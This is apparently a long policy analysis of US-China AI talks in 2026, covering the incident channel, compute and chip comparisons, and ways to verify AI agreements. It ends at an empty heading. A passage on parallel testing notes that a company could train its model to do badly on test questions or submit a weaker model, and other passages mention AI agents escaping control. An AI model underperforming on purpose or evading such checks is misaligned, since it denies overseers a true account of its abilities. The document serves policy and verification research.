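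It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date for it, though Bessent had said earlier in the month that work on a new round had begun. Officials on both sides could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, but by early December nobody had publicly reported a separate session or published an agenda or a result. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan may cover AI.

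### Confidence-building without limits

None of these agreements limits what either country may build or train, and none lets either check what the other reports. Lonergan therefore classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, like those the United States and the Soviet Union adopted during the Cold War, rather than as arms control. She points out that they would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power.

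This helps explain why China agreed. A channel for reporting AI accidents would not lock in an existing gap between the two countries, and a warning about an escaped model would not help anyone find Chinese missiles. But China has also been reluctant to discuss many nuclear confidence-building measures that would not limit its forces, so its agreement on AI is still a departure from past practice. One likely reason is warmer relations with Trump. Another is that Chinese officials treat civilian AI largely as a matter of trade and development, which they routinely discuss with Americans.

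The channel can provide less than Bessent's word "transparency" suggests. The two governments would use it to tell each other about certain events after they had happened, but not to disclose how many chips they had, which models they were training or how they tested them.

### What Chinese specialists would accept

AI Safety in China collected proposals that several Chinese scholars published around the time of the Beijing summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and wanted exchanges on narrow technical subjects. Specialists could compare their methods for testing models, agree on what their terms mean, and run joint or parallel exercises to practise responding to an imagined AI accident. Xiao worried, like LaRoche, that one country might mistake a malfunction for an attack.

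Exercises of this kind would suit two governments that distrust each other, because officials could find out whether they agreed on what counts as a serious incident before one happened, without revealing anything about a real model.

Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague, wants the two governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Sun would start from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and add detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. Outside military uses, Sun lists AI agents that escape control, terrorist misuse and deepfakes as subjects for joint work. Red lines would give the dialogue something definite to negotiate, but the two governments would have to settle who decides whether a model has crossed one. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory could not always tell whether a model had crossed one of their own lines.

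Cai Cuihong insists on mutual exchanges and rejects reviews defined by Washington alone. Cai's other conditions are that the exchanges keep to serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, and that AI governance not become a club of a few powers that excludes developing countries.

The incident channel fits easily within these conditions, and all three scholars' proposals could accommodate it. Checks on advanced systems before release, another item on Bessent's agenda, fit less well. China already requires its own companies to assess the safety of public AI services, so it could hardly object to such checks in principle, but Cai would presumably object if Americans wrote tests that Chinese companies had to pass. The obvious compromise is for each country to test its own models against agreed criteria, but each would then have to trust the other's results.

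Xiao and Sun both work at the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side of a Track 2 dialogue with the Brookings Institution. In Track 2 talks, experts from two countries meet without speaking for their governments. The Tsinghua and Brookings experts have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and national security since 2019, continuing through the official freeze and the change of administration in Washington. The two governments have publicly confirmed only two official sessions on AI, in Geneva and New York. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion Brookings held in October 2026 on practical steps for the official talks.

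Track 2 experts can test a proposal before any official has to defend it, so a government can drop the idea without embarrassment if it fails. However, they cannot commit their governments to anything. Tong Zhao has warned that many senior Chinese experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy. The same is probably true of military AI, so American participants may learn a good deal about Chinese scholars' thinking but much less about the army's plans.

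### The American debate

Americans who follow the talks disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Beijing would make robust commitments on AI and keep them. China's refusal to accept nuclear limits supports his doubt that it would make such commitments, but the evidence that it would break them is weaker. China suspended its nuclear talks with Washington in 2024, but it had not promised to continue them, and it has kept admitting chemical weapons inspectors through years of bad relations. Whether it has kept its promise not to test nuclear weapons is disputed. On this record, China is more reluctant to make commitments than to honour them, which is a stronger reason to seek verification than to avoid negotiating.

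The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to talk to China without signing anything. US policy so far is close to that, since the September agreement consists of two separate announcements with different wording. Talking takes little effort and may prevent a misunderstanding. But an unsigned understanding lets each side describe it as it likes, as happened after Shenzhen.

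Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that each country work on AI safety at home, in parallel. Neither would need to trust the other's promises, because safer models in either country would benefit people in both, whatever the government's motives. The two governments could still share what they learned. The main weakness is that either country might cut back its precautions if it believed the other was gaining a lead by doing so, and parallel work would give neither a reliable way to check whether this was happening.

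Some American companies want to go further than their government does. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways to verify them, and finally setting up a global alert system. The US and China have started with alerts, which require the least of them.

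Trump's opposition to regulation is an obstacle to going further. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the White House summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. In Shenzhen Trump again said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it, though he also spoke of minimum guardrails that day.

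Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy, and Bessent's agenda supports that reading. The gap also limits what Bessent can offer. If Washington will not require American companies to test their models before release, it cannot promise China that they will, and Cai's condition of reciprocity means it cannot ask for tests from Chinese companies alone. Beijing has not had to show how much it would accept in return for an equal American commitment, because Washington has not offered one.

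## Whether China is the weaker side in AI, and what follows

Chinese officials defend nuclear secrecy as something the weaker side needs. They can defend secrecy about AI the same way only if China is weaker in AI too, and by late 2026 whether it was weaker depended heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
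| Largest chip designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
| Score of the best released model, November 2026 | 65 | about 46 |
| Notable models in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index | 50 | 30 |

The installed shares come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them from customs records and production data. An H100-equivalent is the theoretical computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The counts of notable models come from a summary by Caixin Global (2026).

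### Compute, chips and electricity

China is furthest behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than each of the biggest American cloud companies owned, and that their share had been falling. All such figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

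The gap in chip production is wider still. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Nvidia's are about seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei does best at linking chips together. One of its systems joins 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip.

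Other estimates put Huawei much further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring the company to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures imply that the same increase would take Huawei far past Nvidia's current output. The two estimates can't both be right, and Beijing publishes too little to settle the matter.

China has the advantage in electricity, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States. Cheap power helps it run less efficient chips, but can't make up for a shortage of chips. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, China has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured by power consumption. The ownership figure is just over 5%, which suggests that Chinese-owned chips use roughly twice as much power for the same work.

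### Models, people and uses

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. British and American government testers soon found it well behind the leading American models at hacking, though ahead of another strong Chinese model, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which declared America's commanding lead gone after the release, was premature.

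How far its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the leading model depends on the test. On 23 October it scored 55 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the leader (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, with 60% based on private questions or answers, and K3.1 Pro fell to 46 while the leader stayed at 58. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes without meaning to, and private ones make this harder. But Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests with harder ones, so tuning may explain only part of the drop. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, widening the gap to about 19 points.

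Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 put it about eight months behind. But China leads in open-weight models. K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in the world when Moonshot published its weights in November.

The balance is more even in people and in practical use. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists a deep supply of AI engineers among China's strengths. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, China accounts for 41% of top research papers and leads in robots. But China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

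Nobody has a comparable measure for the armed forces. Purchasing notices show what China's army wants, but they are much weaker evidence of what works. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. The hackers evidently found an American model worth using, but one operation is little evidence about the army as a whole.

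### Learning from American answers

Some of China's progress may come from "distillation", in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek "almost certainly" distilled Western models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is relatively poor at hacking. One plausible reason is that American companies train their public models to refuse hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary coding.

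Moonshot credits K3's improvement to its own designs, including a new training method and a more efficient way for the model to relate different parts of a long text. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese site ifeng, She Zongming (2026) writes that K3.1 Pro still improved after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and treats this as a counterexample to the theory that Chinese models owe everything to copying.

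It is one, but few serious critics hold a theory that strong. Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences went up, and a company can invent a good design and still train the model on someone else's output. The column also concedes that Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months after the defences tightened. This fits the American account, though a chip shortage would have had the same effect. On the evidence so far, distillation has probably helped China stay close, but nobody can say how many months it has gained.

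If Chinese companies depend heavily on answers from American models to train their own, China's position is more fragile than its models' scores suggest, because American companies can cut off their access. A limit on American models alone would then eventually slow Chinese models too, because they would have less to learn from.

### What openness would expose

The fear of helping an attacker find targets applies poorly to AI, because outsiders can learn a lot about a large data centre without permission. For *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's analysts followed the construction of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia on satellite images and judged when each building began operating from blurred cooling fans, water vapour and parked cars. They estimated from the cooling equipment and other evidence that the site had 170 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about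 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. A Chinese declaration of the site's address and size would give an attacker little new information.

Losing the site would also differ from losing missiles. As the survival calculation showed, a small nuclear force may deter an attack only if some of it stays hidden, whereas China could still retaliate if every data centre in the country stopped working. This would change if its forces came to depend on a few large computing sites in wartime, but satellites find such sites most easily.

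Some secrecy about data centres is still reasonable. Plans of a site's networks or cooling controls could help a saboteur, and a list of its customers could help American officials decide whom to sanction. Satellites also miss a great deal. Horinger has at most about 4% of China's AI compute, and the smaller sites and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are much harder to count. An agreement could require a total without requiring floor plans or customer names.

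China has the most to lose from declaring that total, because it would expose weaknesses. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. An honest declaration would narrow that range and show Washington how much closing the smuggling routes would hurt China.

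It might also show how much Huawei relies on others. Epoch AI reports that the company's best chip of 2025 used processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and that Huawei would probably use up its stockpile in 2026. Even Chinese engineers' opinions of Huawei's hardware are sensitive. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke in detail about Huawei's systems and his own company's computing resources.

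The claim that openness invites pressure looks like the strongest part of the argument in AI, though it looked like the weakest in nuclear affairs. The United States is already trying to restrict China's supply of chips, and if China were more open, American officials would know better which restrictions would hurt it. But secrecy doesn't fully protect China, because officials who can't tell whether its chip shortage is mild or severe may tighten controls to be safe.

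### Which limits would freeze the gap

Suppose the United States has 5 units of compute and China has 1, which is a little kinder to China than the installed shares. Negotiators could limit the two in several ways:

| Limit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 5 | 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Cut both by half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 3, at the start | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 |
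| Common ceiling of 3, once China reaches it | 3 | 3 | 1 to 1 |

Halving both countries' compute would leave the ratio between them unchanged, although the United States would give up five times as much as China. The common ceiling would constrain only the United States, which would have to give up 2 units, while China could triple its compute. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's compute grew at that rate, it would reach the ceiling in about 11 months.

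A higher ceiling would have a similar effect later. If negotiators set it at 10, neither country would have to cut today. But if both tripled their compute within a year, the United States would have to stop at 10 instead of reaching 15, while China, at 3, could keep growing. "Equal rules" were one of the conditions present when China accepted chemical inspections. For compute, the term can mean either equal duties to stop or an equal maximum, and these favour opposite sides.

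Whether a freeze would hurt China depends on what would happen without one. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by power, will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031, in which case a freeze would leave it somewhat worse off. But Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia, at least until 2028. If so, a freeze in 2026 would leave China in a better relative position than waiting would. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up will resist a freeze, though if Epoch AI's forecast is right, resisting may be a mistake.

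Compute is also only a rough guide to capability. Chinese companies have about a seventh of America's installed compute, yet they have stayed about seven months behind. A ceiling on chips would not stop either side from finding better training methods, just as the test ban did not stop laboratory work, and Chinese engineers have had a lot of practice working with less compute.

### When the leader has more to hide

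In AI, disclosure may hurt the leader more than the follower. An inspector from a country seven months behind might learn how an American laboratory arranges its chips or trains its models, and could take that knowledge home. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory would probably learn less, particularly because Chinese companies already publish so much.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain why a leading state may refuse to cooperate with a rival even on safety. Joint work could help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let it plant a hidden flaw in shared software. The worry about secrets would not be new to the United States, which rejected biological weapons inspections in 2001 partly to protect company secrets.

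The danger depends on what the two sides share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American bombs worked. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification methods is similarly suitable for cooperation between rivals. Comparing tests for dangerous biological knowledge is riskier, because the tests can contain sensitive information.

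Some former American officials think the United States would learn more from contact than it gave away. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks show Washington where China is going with AI (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument makes sense for an American audience, but a Chinese official could quote it as proof that openness exposes weakness.

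Each side would therefore want to hide different things. American companies mainly need to protect their methods and unreleased models, while China mainly needs to hide its shortage of chips and how it fills the gap. Counting chips is a greater threat to China than to the United States, and the reverse is true of examining models and training code.

### Slowing the leader down

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, believe China wants AI arms control because it is behind. They expect it to cheat, and think it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations in the Cold War. They conclude that the United States should refuse and use its control over chips and chipmaking tools to hold China back for as long as it can, which they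 put at up to ten years with the right policies.

They are right that a follower can gain from a limit that binds only the leader, as a common ceiling of 3 would. But by the same arithmetic, a freeze or a proportional cut does not close the gap, so their argument counts against only some limits. Cheating is a more general problem. It depends on whether inspectors could detect a violation large enough to matter, and a country with far fewer chips would need to hide a lot of them to overtake the leader.

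Their account of what China wants is also doubtful. A government that wanted to slow America down would presumably propose limits on compute or model size. China has mainly proposed a new organisation, training for developing countries and exchanges of information about risks. Dodge and Hochberg see the new organisation as a way to spread technology to China and its allies. They may be right, but such a plan is meant to speed China up and does not require anyone to slow down.

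Chris McGuire draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Before the May 2026 Beijing summit, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would refuse any limit that kept it from closing the gap, because it was only eight months behind and believed it could catch up. His argument fits China's record better, since China has spent decades turning down nuclear limits that would have left it in second place.

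McGuire proposes widening the American lead to 18 or 24 months by tightening export controls. China might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on itself in return for modest ones on the United States. That is possible, but China's nuclear history gives little reason to expect it. When China felt most exposed to American and Soviet weapons, it built missiles and hid them. It joined the test ban only after finishing the tests it needed. A China two years behind in AI might try harder to steal models, or buy more chips from smugglers, before negotiating.

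McGuire also considers whether a frightening accident could change Chinese leaders' minds, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did for American and Soviet leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban nine months later. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders have never had such an experience. The Soviet nuclear scare of 1969 came close, but no arms control followed. Scares seem to produce agreements when both sides fear the same thing, but in 1969 China feared the Soviet Union.

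### If both governments fear losing control

Loss of control could be a fear of that kind, since an AI system that nobody can stop would threaten China whichever country had built it. Suppose that for either government, winning the race is worth 100, losing it or agreeing to a verified stop is worth 0, and losing control is worth −1,000. Suppose also that China thinks it has a 30% chance of winning and the United States thinks it has a 70% chance. If the chance of losing control is *p*, racing is worth (1 − *p*) × 30 − 1,000*p* to China. Racing is therefore worth less than a verified stop to China when *p* is above about 3%, and to the United States when *p* is above about 6.5%.

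The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The side that expects to lose has less to gain from racing, so a smaller fear is enough to make it want to stop. China could therefore sincerely ask for limits sooner than the United States would. Dodge and Hochberg would see such a request as a trick, and it would look like one from the outside. Washington could test China's sincerity by offering a freeze, which would protect both countries from the danger without helping China catch up.

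Shared fear would also make cheating less attractive, because a government that secretly trained a dangerous model would run the risk itself. Officials might still cheat if they trusted their own engineers' safeguards more than a rival's. Both governments have to be afraid, because if only one is, the other can demand concessions in return for cooperating. The warning in Qiushi is evidence that some people in the Party take the danger seriously.

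### If China draws level

If China's arguments really come from weakness, they should fade as it catches up. A freeze would no longer leave it behind, a common ceiling would bind both countries equally, and China would have fewer shortages to conceal. Chinese negotiators could then accept the kinds of limits they now call unfair, while Americans might complain that a treaty would stop them from regaining the lead.

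Openness might still decline, and the draft export rules of October 2026 may be an early sign. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report on a document attributed to DeepSeek. The document sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with the best open-weight model and the world's leading systems. Only models in the lowest-numbered tier could be released publicly, under conditions. If the document is genuine, at least one Chinese company expects to publish less as its models approach the world's best. If China overtook the United States, it would still have reasons for secrecy, but they would be a leader's reasons rather than a follower's.

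China probably won't overtake the United States soon through better hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and doubts that China will make its own advanced chip-printing machines before then. A better training method, or AI that speeds up AI research, could change which country has the best models much faster. Neither government can be sure which country would benefit, so both have some reason to prefer a rule they could accept whether ahead or behind. The United States has more to offer in exchange for such a rule while it is still ahead.

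## Which AI verification arrangements fit the record

Governments that want to manage AI's dangers together could ask each other for anything from a public promise to a data centre visit. More intrusive arrangements make it easier to tell whether a country is keeping its word, but China has seldom accepted them for its own weapons. The table lists eight arrangements, roughly in order of intrusiveness, and shows how well each meets the five conditions that were present when China accepted chemical inspections: equal rules, a multilateral body, mostly civilian sites, protection of secrets and a benefit to China.

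| Arrangement | What it reveals | Nearest Chinese precedent | Fit with China's conditions | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of policy | Intentions | No-first-use pledge | Good | Yes |
| Incident notice | Some accidents, afterwards | Missile launch notices | Good | Yes |
| Parallel national testing | Whatever each side publishes | National reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Good, if American companies do the same | Yes |
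| Shared test methods | How each side measures danger | Catalogue of chemicals for the OPCW | Good outside military subjects | Partly |
| Declarations of large data centres | Sites, chips and power | Chemical plant declarations | Fair, under a treaty | Yes |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Satellite images of missile silos | Satellites need no consent, power records do | Above about 10 megawatts |
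| Checks in or beside the chips | What the chips computed | Test-ban monitoring stations | Poor for American chips, fair for jointly built devices | No |
| On-site inspection | Whether declarations are true | Chemical inspections | Fair for civilian sites, poor for military ones | For counting chips only |

### Promises, notices and tests

China already issues policy statements, and in September 2026 it agreed to a channel for incident notices. Neither requires it to change its habits or gives other governments much they can check. Chinese specialists have mostly favored similarly modest measures. In 2024 and 2025, Chinese and European experts held four dialogues on AI and international security, and worked through imagined accidents such as a military system mistaking a civilian ship for a target. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue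 on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they wanted governments to share information about technical flaws and serious incidents, step by step, but they proposed no inspections.

Under parallel testing, each government would test its own country's models for agreed dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, and publish the results. Neither would have to hand a model to the other. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published results of this kind, and Zhao reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found them similar to his company's. This is encouraging because laboratories that separately reach similar results are probably measuring something real.

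Beijing's main demand is that American companies face the same rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster insisted that Washington prove they do before any "substantive" talks. The demand is easier to meet than it sounds. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Washington had by then restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not by Chinese companies, and that an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. It also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, which would go well beyond publishing separate results.

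Published results do not show that a company tested the right model. It could submit a weaker model than the one it uses itself, or train its model to do badly on the test questions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an American research institute's review of verification methods, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Agreeing on test methods would help, but the methods can be sensitive too. Bucknall and colleagues favour joint research on verification. They also consider agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, fairly safe, because these mostly write down what both sides already know. They rate joint testing and shared computing facilities as riskier. Testers use techniques that draw out the best a model can do, and a rival that learned them could improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to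 build that ability a way to measure their progress.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the official talks to a modest exchange of technical good practice, leaving out export controls and open-source policy. It also recommends that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts. China would probably contribute to work like this, as it did when it compiled a catalogue of chemicals for the OPCW.

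### Finding the data centres

Declarations would require more of China. Each government would list its large data centres with their addresses, chips and power supply, much as both now list their chemical plants. China has declared well over a thousand chemical sites but no part of its nuclear arsenal, so its willingness to declare data centres depends a lot on whether its officials think they are more like chemical plants or nuclear weapons.

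A declaration is more useful if other governments can tell when it leaves something out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how large a data centre must be for outsiders to detect it. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. A site a tenth of that size can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below, though four is a very small sample.

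Electricity records could narrow the search, because data centres draw a steady load day and night. But cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a foreign government would need the local utilities to share their records. A site that a country hides on purpose can be even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

How much this matters depends on the limit. DeepSeek's chips averaged about 340 trillion calculations a second when they trained V3. At that rate, 10,000 of them could do about 2.9 × 10²³ calculations a day. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above very different totals:

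| Ban on training runs above | Time needed by 10,000 hidden chips | Time needed by 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 3.4 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ calculations | 34 days | 3.4 days |
| 10²⁷ calculations | 9.3 years | 11 months |

Satellites could therefore help verify a limit of 10²⁷ but would be of very little help with one of 10²⁵. Negotiators would probably have to lower any limit over time, because better training methods let developers get more from each calculation. Hidden sites would matter more each time the limit was lowered.

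China cannot stop foreign satellites from observing its data centres, but it could promise not to bury them or disguise their cooling equipment, much as Washington and Moscow left their missile bases uncamouflaged. China would give up less by doing this than by leaving its missiles unconcealed.

### Checking what the chips did

A satellite cannot show what a data centre computes, so engineers have proposed measuring this inside the chips or beside them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant counter of each chip's calculations, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

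*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem with new features inside chips. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither country could be sure what else the other's chip did. Scholars at Fudan University write that American rules of January 2026, which route chips bound for China through the United States for testing, have already heightened Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors.

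Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices attached to the cables between chips. Both countries could inspect these devices, and factories that make older types of chip could produce them, so China would not depend on American or Taiwanese suppliers. Each device would record a short code for every batch of data that passed along the cable. The code would reveal nothing about the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code. Inspectors would later pick some periods at random, and the owner would send the original data from those periods to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would check the data against the codes, rerun part of the work and report only whether it had broken the rules, so the inspectors would never see the model.

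The closest thing in China's record is the group of test-ban stations on its soil, which send agreed kinds of measurement to Vienna.

Specialists disagree about how soon such devices could work. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design and install some within several months of concentrated effort, and that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six independent layers of checks but expect cheats to get round the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

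Their caution looks right. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that records network traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports electrical measurements from one Nvidia H200, whereas a real site would have thousands of chips. Those measurements included training hidden in sessions declared as serving users. The field is also tiny. About 40 people attended the workshop described in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

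Even a perfect record of what a chip did would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous, and nobody has an instrument that would. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

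Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews with engineers the verification methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. They are also among the least plausible in China, where an engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would probably risk prosecution. American officials might hesitate too, since interviewers could try to recruit the engineers as spies.

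### A chemical-style inspection of a data centre

Physical inspection is the only one of the six verification methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that counts as usable now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that giving inspectors more access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every data centre with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and open these sites to inspections like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would confirm how much computing power each country has, without trying to find out what it is used for.

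China and the United States would probably disagree about who should carry out inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) left the powers and voting rules of an inspecting body to later research, and these are still unsettled. China would want an international organisation in which it had a vote. Trump has rejected "globalist" control of AI, and Washington would be very unlikely to accept inspectors from the organisation China has set up in Shanghai. Inspection teams led by a third country might satisfy both governments, as Saudi officials did in the search of the Yinhe. Avellar and Grunewald consider using accredited private auditors to check exported chips, and a treaty could use such auditors if each government could veto the choice of firm.

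The inspectors might give five days' notice, as inspectors do at ordinary chemical plants. Before they arrived, the operator would switch off screens, cover network diagrams and cooling controls, and take customers' names off the racks. The inspectors would count the servers, read the electricity meter and look at the cabling, which shows how many chips can work together on one job. They would then choose servers at random and have the chips sign a message with their secret keys, which dummy chips could not do.

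If the site declares 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and the operator has replaced 62 servers with dummies to use the real ones elsewhere, a test of 60 servers has about a 96% chance of exposing at least one dummy. But five days' notice might give the operator enough time to bring the real servers back, so the inspectors would want shorter notice or seals on the racks.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that even with managed access, inspectors could learn about a site's hardware and its weaknesses, or about its security systems. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would also appear only on Malaysia's list, and only if Malaysia joined.

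Military sites are the hardest part, since exempting them completely would leave an obvious place to hide chips. The two governments could allow each side a fixed number of uninspected chips at these sites. Five thousand chips could handle a good deal of translation and image analysis, but would need more than 18 years to do 10²⁷ calculations. Someone would still have to confirm that the bases held only 5,000. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor even if the army moved them to secret locations. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, though China's policy of military-civil fusion makes that harder.

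China would probably refuse challenge inspections of undeclared military sites, requests based on American intelligence, and any requirement to declare smuggled chips that didn't come with an amnesty. The United States would probably refuse to give inspectors access to model weights or training methods. It might also object to the number of visits. If inspectors divided visits in proportion to installed compute, the United States would receive about seven for every one in China. Negotiators could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's yearly cap on visits to each country.

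An arrangement like this could meet four of China's five conditions, but it lacks the fifth, a benefit to China. The chemical treaty secured China's trade in chemicals. The obvious equivalent for AI would be access to advanced chips, which Congress was moving to restrict further in December 2026. China also has more at stake than it did with chemical weapons, because it has large military and economic plans for AI. Counting chips at civilian sites is therefore compatible with China's record, but Beijing is unlikely to accept it soon or without getting something in return.

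*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. It would require continuous on-site verification at declared computing clusters, which it compares to the American rule that slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present. China has never accepted anything like continuous on-site verification for a technology it considers vital to its security.

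### Whether weak measures lead anywhere

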